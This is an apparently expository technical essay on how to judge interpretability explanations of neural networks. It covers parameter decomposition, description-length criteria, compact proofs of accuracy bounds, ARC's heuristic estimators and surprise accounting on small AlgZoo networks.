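In Apollo Research's method, the components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any given input, and each should be as simple as possible. What the network does on an input can then be described by a short list of simple components.

Training proceeds as follows.

1. Run the network on an input and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
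2. Add together the *k* components that contribute most, and run the network with only those weights.
3. Adjust the components to reduce the difference between the two outputs, D( f_θ(x), f_κ(x) ), where f_κ is the network with only the chosen components.
4. Penalise complicated components. The ideal penalty is the total rank of all the weight matrices in the active components.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent input directions that affect its output. A rank-one matrix depends on one input direction and produces output along one direction, so it is the simplest kind of nonzero matrix.

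Apollo Research tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms it already knew. The method recovered features in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. It also separated computations that a network carried out in compressed form and identified representations spread over several layers. But every component is as large as the whole network, so the method needs far too much memory to use on a large model. Goodfire also describes the early methods as brittle.

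*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Lucius Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey, keeps the three requirements but uses much smaller parts. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where *v* is the direction that a piece reads and *u* is the direction that it writes. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so that the method can separate overlapping mechanisms. A second network estimates the causal importance *g* of each piece on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). Training then multiplies each piece by a random number *m* between *g* and 1 and minimises two quantities: the KL divergence between the original predictions and those of the altered network, and the sum of the importances, each raised to some power *p*. The first makes the estimates of importance honest, and the second keeps the list of needed pieces short.

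Removing pieces in random combinations keeps us from overlooking pieces whose contributions cancel. Suppose we split the output weights of the exclusive-or network, (1, −2), into (1, 0) and (0, −2). On the input (1,1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the two pieces contribute 2 and −2. Removing both leaves the correct output, 0, but removing only one changes it to 2 or −2, so both pieces count as necessary.

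The same requirement rules out a lookup table with a separate component for each input. The table reproduces every output perfectly as long as the components for all other inputs are switched off, but those components ruin the output when random removals leave many of them partly on.

Later researchers used parameter decomposition to find induction heads in a toy transformer and applied the stochastic version to a single layer of GPT-2 small.

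### A language model in 9,972 pieces

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, in what appears to be the largest published decomposition. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging removals and a penalty on pieces that matter too often. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, leaving out the tables that convert between words and activations. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 pieces allowed, and an average of 205 pieces mattered at each position in a text.

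The intact model's loss was 2.71. It was 2.72 with every piece switched on and 2.84 with random partial removals. When the researchers kept only the pieces with an importance above zero, the loss rose to 2.94, which the model had reached after about 12% of its training. By the same measure, the GPT-4 autoencoder with 16 million features scored 10% for a single layer. The 12% figure covers all the layers, but the models are so different that the comparison is only rough.

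The results were much worse when the adversary had time to search. After 20 steps, the removals it found produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the intact model. This rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Removing certain sets of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore ruins the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too much to ask, because an adversary can exploit random interference from circuits that play almost no part in the normal computation. They don't know how much robustness is enough, though, and suspect that much more is achievable.

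Feature splitting was not a problem. When the decomposition was repeated with between half and four times as many available pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counting only pieces active at least once per million tokens. In transcoders trained for comparison, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This supports the argument for random and adversarial removals, since a piece invented for one narrow context would interfere in others.

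Interventions also suggest that the pieces correspond to parts of the computation. One pair of pieces makes several attention heads in the same layer attend to recent text. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent text, while removing most other pieces of the same matrix made little difference. An account that treated each head as a unit would have split this mechanism across several units.

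In another test, the researchers rewrote one piece by hand to make the model complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method using 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. They chose an example that looked favourable, so the result is only a proof of concept.

Compressing the weights comes closer to explaining a network than compressing its activations. It can distinguish the exclusive-or network from the OR network, because their weights differ. But a list of the weights that matter on an input doesn't show how those pieces interact inside the neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues call the length of that list a proxy for their real goal, a short description of the computation, and say they have no principled general measure of how simple a piece is.

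### Representation cost and interpretation cost

Gauderis and colleagues propose a more general measure, which they call compositional description length. They represent a decomposition as a wiring diagram of parts and connections, and count

L(diagram) + Σ L(part) + L(interpretation)

The first two terms make up the representation cost, which researchers can calculate from the network and a chosen code. The last term is the interpretation cost, the number of bits needed to connect the parts to concepts the reader already has, so it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the shortest version of the explanation is never longer than the total, so reducing the total lowers an upper limit on that length.

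A decomposition must meet a faithfulness threshold for each part before its length matters. The user can apply that threshold to ordinary inputs or, for causal claims, to interventions.

Suppose a researcher finds a new decomposition that leaves the network's function unchanged and has a lower representation cost. The new explanation is at least as good as the old one exactly when

decrease in representation cost ≥ increase in interpretation cost

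For example, a decomposition might save 300 bits by replacing familiar parts with unfamiliar ones. If the reader needs 400 more bits to understand the new parts, the explanation is worse.

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate the representation cost with a small classifier that takes 64 input numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. They use 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each part or connection. The last column below shows the same calculation with 1 bit per weight.

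| Decomposition | Parts and connections | Weights | Bits, at 8 per weight | Bits, at 1 per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single undivided map | 3 | 256 | 2,096 | 304 |
| Animal and colour parts that share an intermediate step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 | 368 |
| Separate animal and colour parts | 9 | 200 | 1,744 | 344 |

At 8 bits per weight, the description gets shorter as the parts become more separate, but at 1 bit per weight, the undivided map has the shortest description. The order changes at about 1.7 bits per weight, below which the extra wiring adds more bits than the separation saves on weights. The constants therefore determine the direction of the inequality in this example, although Gauderis and colleagues write that the constants matter less than the direction.

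The interpretation cost is harder to handle, because nobody knows how to measure it for a particular reader. Gauderis and colleagues suggest building it into the code. If decompositions with shorter codes are always at least as easy to interpret, any reduction in representation cost satisfies the criterion. Researchers would design such a code by giving shorter strings to kinds of structure they expect people to understand, such as sparsity or hierarchy.

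This guarantee follows from the definition, and it is only as good as the code. The code has to reflect which decompositions people find easier, and knowing that is most of the original problem. The hope that such a code exists rests on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the weak principle of explanatory optimism, roughly that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. Gauderis and colleagues say their proofs don't depend on it. If the conjecture is false for some network, they expect attempts at compression to fail, which would be informative. But a failed attempt could also mean the search was poor or the researchers chose the wrong code.

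### Short in which code?

Mathematicians proved in the 1960s that the choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program for any given data by at most a fixed number of bits, because one can always add a translator from one language to the other. The translator hardly matters for a very large dataset, but it could be longer than an explanation of a few thousand bits, so we can't use the theorem to determine which of two short explanations is really shorter.

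The two-entry and three-entry dictionaries for A and B had different description lengths because the code treated each entry separately. A code that also used how often entries occur together would take 0.94 bits when A and B are unrelated and 0.68 bits when they usually coincide, with either dictionary, because both distinguish the same four situations. We prefer one dictionary over the other only because we require that readers understand each feature by itself. That requirement is sensible, but it is an assumption about readers that we couldn't have derived from compression.

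A short description can also leave out the interesting part. When we split the output weights of the exclusive-or network in two, the network needed both pieces on the input (1,1). Left together, the weights form a single rank-one piece that contributes 2 − 2 = 0 on that input however much of it we remove, so it matters on only two of the four inputs. By the standards of parameter decomposition, the single piece describes those weights better, but it hides the subtraction that makes the network compute exclusive or.

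Something similar happens in the animal-and-colour classifier. That network is linear, so we can multiply the two matrices in its animal pathway into one. By the same count, at 8 bits per weight, this version takes 1,136 bits, far fewer than any of the three decompositions in the table. It computes the same function but omits a step that the network performs.

Bushnaq and colleagues found signs of this problem in their decompositions. Some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the piece's direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way. These pieces were still rank-one, so the limit on rank did nothing to separate the two computations. To discourage such combinations, the researchers had added the penalty on pieces that matter too often, but they aren't confident that it is the best choice.

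There is also some evidence for the assumption. Bushnaq and colleagues used an "intruder" test, in which a language model is given several inputs that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and must pick out the odd one. When the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, the pieces scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders. This suggests that the pieces respond to coherent kinds of input. But the test doesn't measure what a piece does to the output, and the researchers didn't test the assumption directly by comparing shorter and longer descriptions of the same computation.

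A better experiment would fix the code in advance, produce faithful descriptions of different lengths, and test which ones help people predict what a network will do on new inputs or after an intervention. The shortest description might not help the most. Gauderis and colleagues point out that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power, and a person may find a longer description with the steps written out easier to understand than a short one they have to unpack.

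## From proofs to heuristic arguments

A criterion based on proof measures the work a reader has to do to use a description, which description length leaves out. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove a good lower bound on its accuracy with far less computation than it takes to run the network on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, made this idea precise and tested it on small transformers. They also found that a bound can become useless when the proof has to cover parts of the network that nobody has explained. Heuristic arguments avoid this problem by estimating the accuracy without guaranteeing it. They treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

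### Short proofs of tight bounds

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program C that takes the network's weights and returns a number *b*. The second is a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights are, *b* is never higher than the network's true average score:

C(weights) = b ≤ E[ f(y, M(x)) ]

Here M is the network, *x* is an input, *y* is the right answer, and *f* is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The argument is short, so the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to run C. The bound's tightness is *b* divided by the true accuracy.

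Two proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy are always available. We can run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time, or we can state that the accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no time but is uninformative. A complete copy of the network allows only the first proof, and an explanation with no content allows only the second. An explanation has to make possible a better compromise between the time a proof takes and the tightness of its bound. A false explanation leads to a poor bound but can't make the proof invalid, because the inequality holds for any weights.

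Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copies whatever it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number. They used this account to build 102 proof strategies.

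| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper approximation of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The cubic proof uses the fact that this kind of transformer must answer correctly on a sequence if it answers correctly on certain simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers. The program therefore needs to check only combinations of three numbers instead of all 16.8 million inputs. The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking even those combinations by replacing parts of the network with approximations suggested by the explanation and allowing for the largest error each approximation could cause.

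The saving in computation grows with the size of the task. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, running the model on every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is infeasible. The cubic proof took under two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4%.

The tightness of the bound also depended on how accurate the explanation was. Many of the sub-cubic proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same kind, which have similar lengths, the bound tended to be tighter for networks in which this was closer to true. This is good evidence that the criterion measures something about the explanation, although the comparison covers only one task.

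### Larger proofs

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives a later proof that bears on the dispute over how small networks multiply in a group. The team trained 100 networks on the permutations of five objects. They combined observations from the two conflicting explanations into a new one, and used it to build an idealised version of each network. Their program calculates the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above any other, then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be correct.

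The new explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. For most of the others, the bound was 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that many of these networks departed from the explanation. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks in which they found no departure. Proofs based on the earlier explanation by Dashiell Stander and colleagues gave a bound of 0% for every network.

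Stander and colleagues supported their explanation with causal interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network to which the explanation could not apply and got results in the same direction, so in this case the interventions were weaker evidence than a tight proof would have been. However, Wu and colleagues warn against concluding too much from a bound of 0%. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves many choices, and a partly correct explanation may yield a poor bound because one of those choices was needlessly cautious.

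In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analyzed a layer that earlier accounts of modular addition had described only by running it on all the inputs. They found that each neuron in effect calculates the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, so the layer approximates an integral. This let them bound the layer's error in time proportional to its number of weights.

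A person had to write each of these proofs for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs many layers from a single list of features. The method works in principle for any network, but on a language model with 33 million weights, the bound was vacuous for the whole model and informative only within a single layer of neurons.

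### Why the bounds loosen

The crosscoder proof carries its error forward one layer at a time. If εₗ is the largest possible error after layer *l*, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + (new error at layer l)

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. Suppose every layer can double an error and adds at most 0.01 of its own. After 12 layers the bound is about 41. The real error may stay close to 0.01, because few errors point in the direction that a layer stretches most, but the proof can't assume this.

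Gross and colleagues describe a proof as an ablation that gives the unexplained parts of a network the worst possible values, instead of zeros, averages or random ones. The proof must also assume that these values combine in the worst possible way, unless someone shows that they can't. Suppose one part of a network adds *y* to a score and another subtracts the same *y*, where *y* is between 0 and 10. If we bounded the parts separately, we would have to allow for the score falling by 10, even though the two parts cancel and the score never changes. One of Gross and colleagues' techniques accounts for such shared quantities, and without it the sub-cubic bound in the table falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

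This technique needs a known connection, but often there are only many small errors with no apparent pattern. Suppose 10,000 unexplained parts each move the score by +0.1 or −0.1, and the network answers correctly as long as together they don't lower it by more than 50. In the worst case they lower it by 1,000, so a worst-case bound can't prove that the network answers correctly. If the signs are unrelated, the total has a standard deviation of 10, and the probability of a fall of more than 50 is about 3 in 10 million. To use this probability in a proof, we would have to show that the signs are unrelated, or at least that they don't line up on many inputs.

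Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to shorten their proof further. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices together, and the product is very close to a simple form. When they approximated each matrix separately, the errors were still small, but their worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect that in many networks no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up.

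Researchers have obtained proofs about larger models by making much narrower claims. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can be from GPT-2's activations when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. They treat each layer separately because their verification methods don't yet scale to the whole model. The bounds grew in later layers, but so did the errors they found by searching for bad inputs, so the growth wasn't only due to loose bounds. Retraining one autoencoder cut its proven bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies attention mechanisms in a similar neighbourhood of one input, and reports that its certificates get looser as the network's dimension grows.

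The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard, because a proof has to rule out every accidental interaction, and it is very hard to prove that structure is absent. Mathematicians have the same difficulty with questions unrelated to neural networks.

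### Presuming independence

Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Most people would still estimate a tenth, because we know of nothing in the definition of π that favours one digit over another. If we also treat neighbouring digits as unrelated, we expect two zeros in a row at about one position in a hundred. We reached both estimates by reasoning from what we know and assuming that we hadn't overlooked anything relevant, not by proving them or counting digits.

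Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, make this assumption the basis of a general method. If we can estimate X and Y but know nothing about how they are related, we use

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

and revise the estimate if someone points out a relation. They credit the principle to existing mathematical practice, and in particular to the mathematician Terence Tao. Their aim is to turn it into something as exact as the rules for checking a proof.

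We can apply it to a small circuit. The inputs *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and are independent, so each has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. The circuit computes

u = a + b
v = b + c
output = u × v

The means of *u* and *v* are both 1. If we presume that *u* and *v* are independent, the estimated mean of the output is 1 × 1 = 1. Someone then points out that both contain *b*. We can account for this with the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances of their terms:

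Cov(u, v) = Cov(a, b) + Cov(a, c) + Var(b) + Cov(b, c) = 0 + 0 + 1/4 + 0 = 1/4

The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, so adding the covariance raises the estimate to 1.25, the exact average over all eight inputs.

Covariances only describe pairs of variables. Let *s* be the exclusive or of *a* and *b*. Each of *a*, *b* and *s* is 1 half the time, and every pair of them has a covariance of zero, so we would estimate the probability that all three are 1 as 1/8. The true probability is 0, because *s* is 0 whenever *a* and *b* are both 1. The third-order joint cumulant of *a*, *b* and *s* equals −1/8 and corrects the estimate. Means and covariances are first-order and second-order cumulants, and each higher order captures dependence among larger groups of variables, which the lower orders don't capture.

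Christiano and colleagues' method, cumulant propagation, calculates these quantities step by step from the inputs to the output. It can't track all of them in a large circuit, because even 1,000 nodes form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. Instead, the method takes a list of which correlations to track and treats the rest as zero. On this view, the explanation of a circuit is the list of correlations that someone has to supply for the estimate to be accurate.

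ARC also tried the approach on the transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Its calculation roughly follows the cubic proof, but it approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates are much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

### What an estimator should do

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and either accepts the proof or remains undecided. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program for heuristic arguments, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a precisely defined quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and always returns a number, G(Y | Π), as its best guess. It doesn't look for arguments itself, so its estimates are only as good as the arguments that people supply. They would like G to have six properties:

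1. It estimates constants correctly: G(c | Π) = c.
2. It is linear: G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π).
3. It respects proofs. Anyone who can prove that X ≥ 0 can write an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments Π contains.
4. Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimates.
5. Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change them either.
6. It presumes independence. If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) · G(Y | Π).

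The fourth and sixth properties are still informal, because nobody has defined exactly what makes an argument irrelevant or what counts as a reason.

It is easy to build an estimator with some of these properties. Christiano and colleagues describe one that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 but are too hard to calculate. We can prove only that AB is between 0 and 1, so the estimate is 1/2. The estimates for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also 1/2. These four products always add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2, so the estimator isn't linear. If we instead treat A and B as independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the estimate for each product is 1/4, and the estimates add up to 1.

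We could also estimate a circuit's average output by running it on random inputs. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² this way would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, but for many circuits a heuristic argument can distinguish them quickly. Christiano and colleagues also think that deducing the average from the circuit's structure helps explain why it has that value, while sampling doesn't, though they can't yet make that distinction precise. ARC grades heuristic arguments both by how much they treat as coincidence and by how accurate they are compared with sampling.

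### An estimator that can't predict its own errors

Two years later, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) added the requirement that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that an estimate was too low, it should already have raised that estimate.

They illustrate this with the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone calculates a digit, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate of the sum of all 20 is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Once all the digits are known, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. Each proof changes the estimate, but at the start there was no reason to expect a change in one direction more than the other.

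The first formal condition is iterated estimation. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ taken from it,

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

The inner G is the program's estimate of Y given all the arguments in Π. The outer G estimates that value given only Π′, and the result must equal the estimate of Y given Π′. In the example, the estimator's prediction of its estimate after it receives the first digit should be 90, even though the later estimate turns out to be 90.5. Probability theory has a similar rule, the law of iterated expectations.

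Errors can average out to zero and still follow a pattern. Suppose that whenever an estimator puts a quantity X at +1, its estimate of Y is 2 too low, and whenever it puts X at −1, its estimate of Y is 2 too high. Adding twice the estimate of X to the estimate of Y would remove the error completely. The second condition, error orthogonality, rules this out:

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0

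where Π₁ and Π₂ are both taken from Π. The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is the estimate of X. The condition requires the estimator to expect no correlation between them.

Both conditions concern an estimator's estimates of its own output, which causes two problems. A program could recognise expressions of this form and simply return the required answer, so it would meet the first condition without being any good. An honest program would have to reason about itself, and it is likely to be complicated. Christiano and colleagues therefore also tried an external test, in which the actual errors must be uncorrelated with some chosen predictor X across a known distribution D of problems:

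E_Y∼D [ (Y − f(Y)) · X ] = 0

Here f(Y) is the estimate. This is easier to check but can be very hard to achieve. For one family of problems, the average product of correlated normal variables, they proved that computing a linear estimator of this kind is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula, a task with no known efficient method. They conjecture that no other accurate estimator would be practical to compute, although approximate accuracy is achievable in some cases.

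### Overturned and cherry-picked arguments

An argument that presumes independence can assign probability 1 to a false conclusion. About one in ln N of the whole numbers up to N is prime, so if we presume that *x* and *x* + 1 are prime independently, we expect infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues stress that these probabilities account for bad luck but not for the possibility of having overlooked something.

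The missing fact can be much harder to find. The same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, although solutions should be rare. A search up to a million finds none, which has a probability of about 5% under the heuristic argument. The missing fact is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into infinitely many larger ones, so the solutions are far from independent. Mathematicians analyzed this pattern and showed that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one and that no solutions exist, which lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.

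Christiano and colleagues reply that such reversals are unusual. For fourth powers, the first estimate of the probability of a solution was 2.8%, and successive corrections moved it to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%. They reviewed unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They call this figure rough because they had no exact rules to stop them from accepting bad arguments. Nobody has searched a newly trained network for hidden structure the way number theorists have searched the whole numbers for centuries, and training could have produced exactly the kind of correlation that a default assumption of independence leaves out.

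Arguments can mislead even when they are all correct. In the square-root example, nine of the 20 digits are 5 or more. Proving only those nine would raise the estimate from 90 to 109.5, while proving only the other 11 would lower it to 58.5. The true sum is 78.

Christiano and colleagues accept that no estimator can avoid this. A valid argument can move even an ideal reasoner the wrong way, so they don't require each new argument to improve the estimate. An estimator takes a set of arguments, so anyone can respond to a selective set by adding the arguments it left out. The estimate is right once all 20 digits are included, but Christiano and colleagues also discuss cases where cherry-picking keeps an estimator from reaching a reasonable answer in any finite time.

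They set a stricter test for well-supported estimates. It should be possible to write the original argument so that the estimate stays close to its value whatever misleading arguments someone adds. If an estimator passed, spurious objections would barely change its estimate of, say, the expected number of twin primes, but a real discovery still could. ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions about networks by searching thoroughly for structure, instead of allowing for every structure that might exist. That seems reasonable, but nobody has said how to tell when a search has been thorough enough.

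In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. The midpoint estimator respects proofs, but it isn't linear and doesn't presume independence. Cumulant propagation is based on the presumption of independence, but it doesn't respect proofs. It often estimates probabilities below 0 or above 1, which an estimator that respected proofs couldn't do once given the easy proof that a probability lies between 0 and 1. The 2024 paper added iterated estimation and error orthogonality to these properties, and still described the estimator as a hypothetical algorithm.

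## Surprise accounting: when nothing is left to coincidence

Someone can make a heuristic estimate accurate by finding the structure that produces a number, or by adding arguments selectively until the estimate happens to fit. Surprise accounting, which ARC introduced in 2024, is meant to tell these apart by counting how much coincidence an explanation relies on and how much it leaves over:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

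An event with probability *p* has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so a result that had an even chance adds one bit. The surprise of the explanation covers everything about the network that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who accepts the explanation. ARC compares the two to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but both surprises are measured in bits, so we can add them. An extra observation is worth including if it removes more surprise than it adds.

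### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its top and bottom halves each take all eight inputs and combine them in pairs, through seven gates, into a single value. A final gate combines the two values. Any wire into a gate may carry a NOT, which flips the wire's value. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

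With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Three observations reduce it.

1. The final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so noticing this adds 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves only 0.415 bits of surprise for each output.
2. The NOTs follow a pattern. We can pair each wire in the top half with one in the bottom half. In the eight pairs at the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In the other seven pairs, both wires have one or neither does. These 15 observations add 15 bits. Paired wires at the inputs therefore always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. If we presume that the AND and OR gates are independent, the correlation halves at each layer and is −1/8 at the final gate, which raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to about 0.78.
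3. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. The seven pairs add 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws (for instance, "not both" means the same as "at least one is false"), the bottom half is now the exact negation of the top half. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
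|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOTs saves less than a tenth of a bit by itself, but the final step depends on it. A search that kept only observations with an obvious immediate benefit could easily discard it.

We knew from the start that the circuit always outputs TRUE, but we rarely know in advance that a claim about a real network is true. ARC suggested, in a reply to readers, starting from a weaker claim that sampling supports, such as "TRUE on at least 99% of inputs", and looking for the explanation with the least total surprise. The 23-bit explanation is probably still the best for that claim, and it implies that the output is TRUE on the untested inputs too.

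### When an explanation is complete

The post's author had built the circuit himself, so there was little reason to look for more structure. He chose the top half at random, copied and negated it to make the bottom half, and joined the halves with an OR. This fixed 23 yes-or-no choices: seven gates and 14 possible NOTs in the bottom half, the match between the two wires into the final gate, and the final gate itself. ARC reasons that if an explanation's total surprise equals the amount of deliberate selection behind a behaviour, we have no reason to expect a better explanation.

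ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) turns this into a definition of full understanding for trained networks. What needs explaining is the network's average loss or accuracy, and the explanation is a mechanistic estimate of it, a number deduced from the network's structure and not inferred from sampled outputs. Someone fully understands the network if

total surprise ≤ bits of optimisation used to select the network

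Bits of optimisation measure how selective a process was. Choosing the best of 1,024 randomly generated networks uses 10 bits. Training selects for an outcome that would be unlikely by chance, so an explanation of the trained network may contain as many bits of coincidence as training used bits of optimisation. If it contains more, it has probably missed some regularity.

By this definition, a lookup table can be a complete explanation. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the answers follow no pattern. A table that lists what the network stores for each question adds 1,000 bits. Training also had to supply about 1,000 bits of optimisation, because a network that guessed would get every answer right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The table therefore qualifies, and ARC accepts this result. But if the questions were whether each of 1,000 numbers is even, an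 explanation of how the network reads the last digit would probably have a much lower total than the table. I think both results are right, because if the criterion always required a pattern, we would have to keep searching for one even where none exists.

### Forty bits for ten parameters

AlgZoo is a collection of small networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights), which ARC trained on simple tasks and published as test cases. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a short list of activations called the hidden state:

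new state = max(0, A · old state + b · new number)
scores = C · final state

A, *b* and C contain the weights. The numbers in the sequence come from a standard normal distribution, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score.

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, *x* and then *y*, so the second-largest is simply the smaller. It has 10 parameters and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. After analysing it, ARC wrote down a version with weights of 1 and −1 whose final state is

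( max(0, y − x), max(0, x − y) )

It scores the first position as the first of these numbers minus the second, and the second position as the second minus the first. If *x* is 3 and *y* is 5, the state is (2, 0), the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly chooses the first position. This version is always right, so we need to explain why the trained network comes so close to it.

Let Δ be the second position's score minus the first's. It should be positive when *x* is larger than *y* and negative when *y* is larger. Each neuron outputs either a weighted sum or zero, so the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, Δ = px − qy for some positive *p* and *q*. ARC accounts for the surprise as follows.

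- Rescale the hidden neurons so that each entry of *b* is 1 or −1. This gives an exactly equivalent network whatever the weights are, so it adds nothing.
- Check the signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of the four entries of A is larger or smaller than 1 in size. This adds 14 bits, and the arrangement of the wedges follows by deduction.
- In four of the wedges, check whether *p* or *q* is larger. This adds 4 bits, and guarantees that Δ has the right sign there.
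- In the two wedges that contain the line x = y, check that *p* and *q* are almost equal. They agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹, which adds 11 bits for each wedge, or 22 in all.

The total is about 40 bits. The same facts give the error rate. In the last two wedges, the network's dividing line is slightly tilted from x = y. The slivers between the two lines cover about 2⁻¹¹ radians of the full 2π, and normally distributed pairs are equally likely to lie in any direction. The predicted error rate is therefore 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, so almost no surprise remains.

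ARC thinks 40 bits is also a plausible amount of optimisation, because training probably had to make *p* and *q* nearly equal. It is "relatively comfortable" in claiming full understanding, although nobody measured the optimisation independently.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and has an accuracy of 98.5%. It has only 32 parameters, but checking every region one by one would add too much surprise. ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries between parts of the network. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network but is less sure than with the smaller one. The analysis allowed ARC to construct an improved version by hand with an accuracy of 99.99%.

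The network that ARC has failed to understand has 16 hidden neurons, takes 10 numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Its 432 weights take 13,824 bits to store at 32 bits each, and that is an upper limit on the bits of optimisation. The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and a one-bit check in each of 14,000 regions would exceed the limit.

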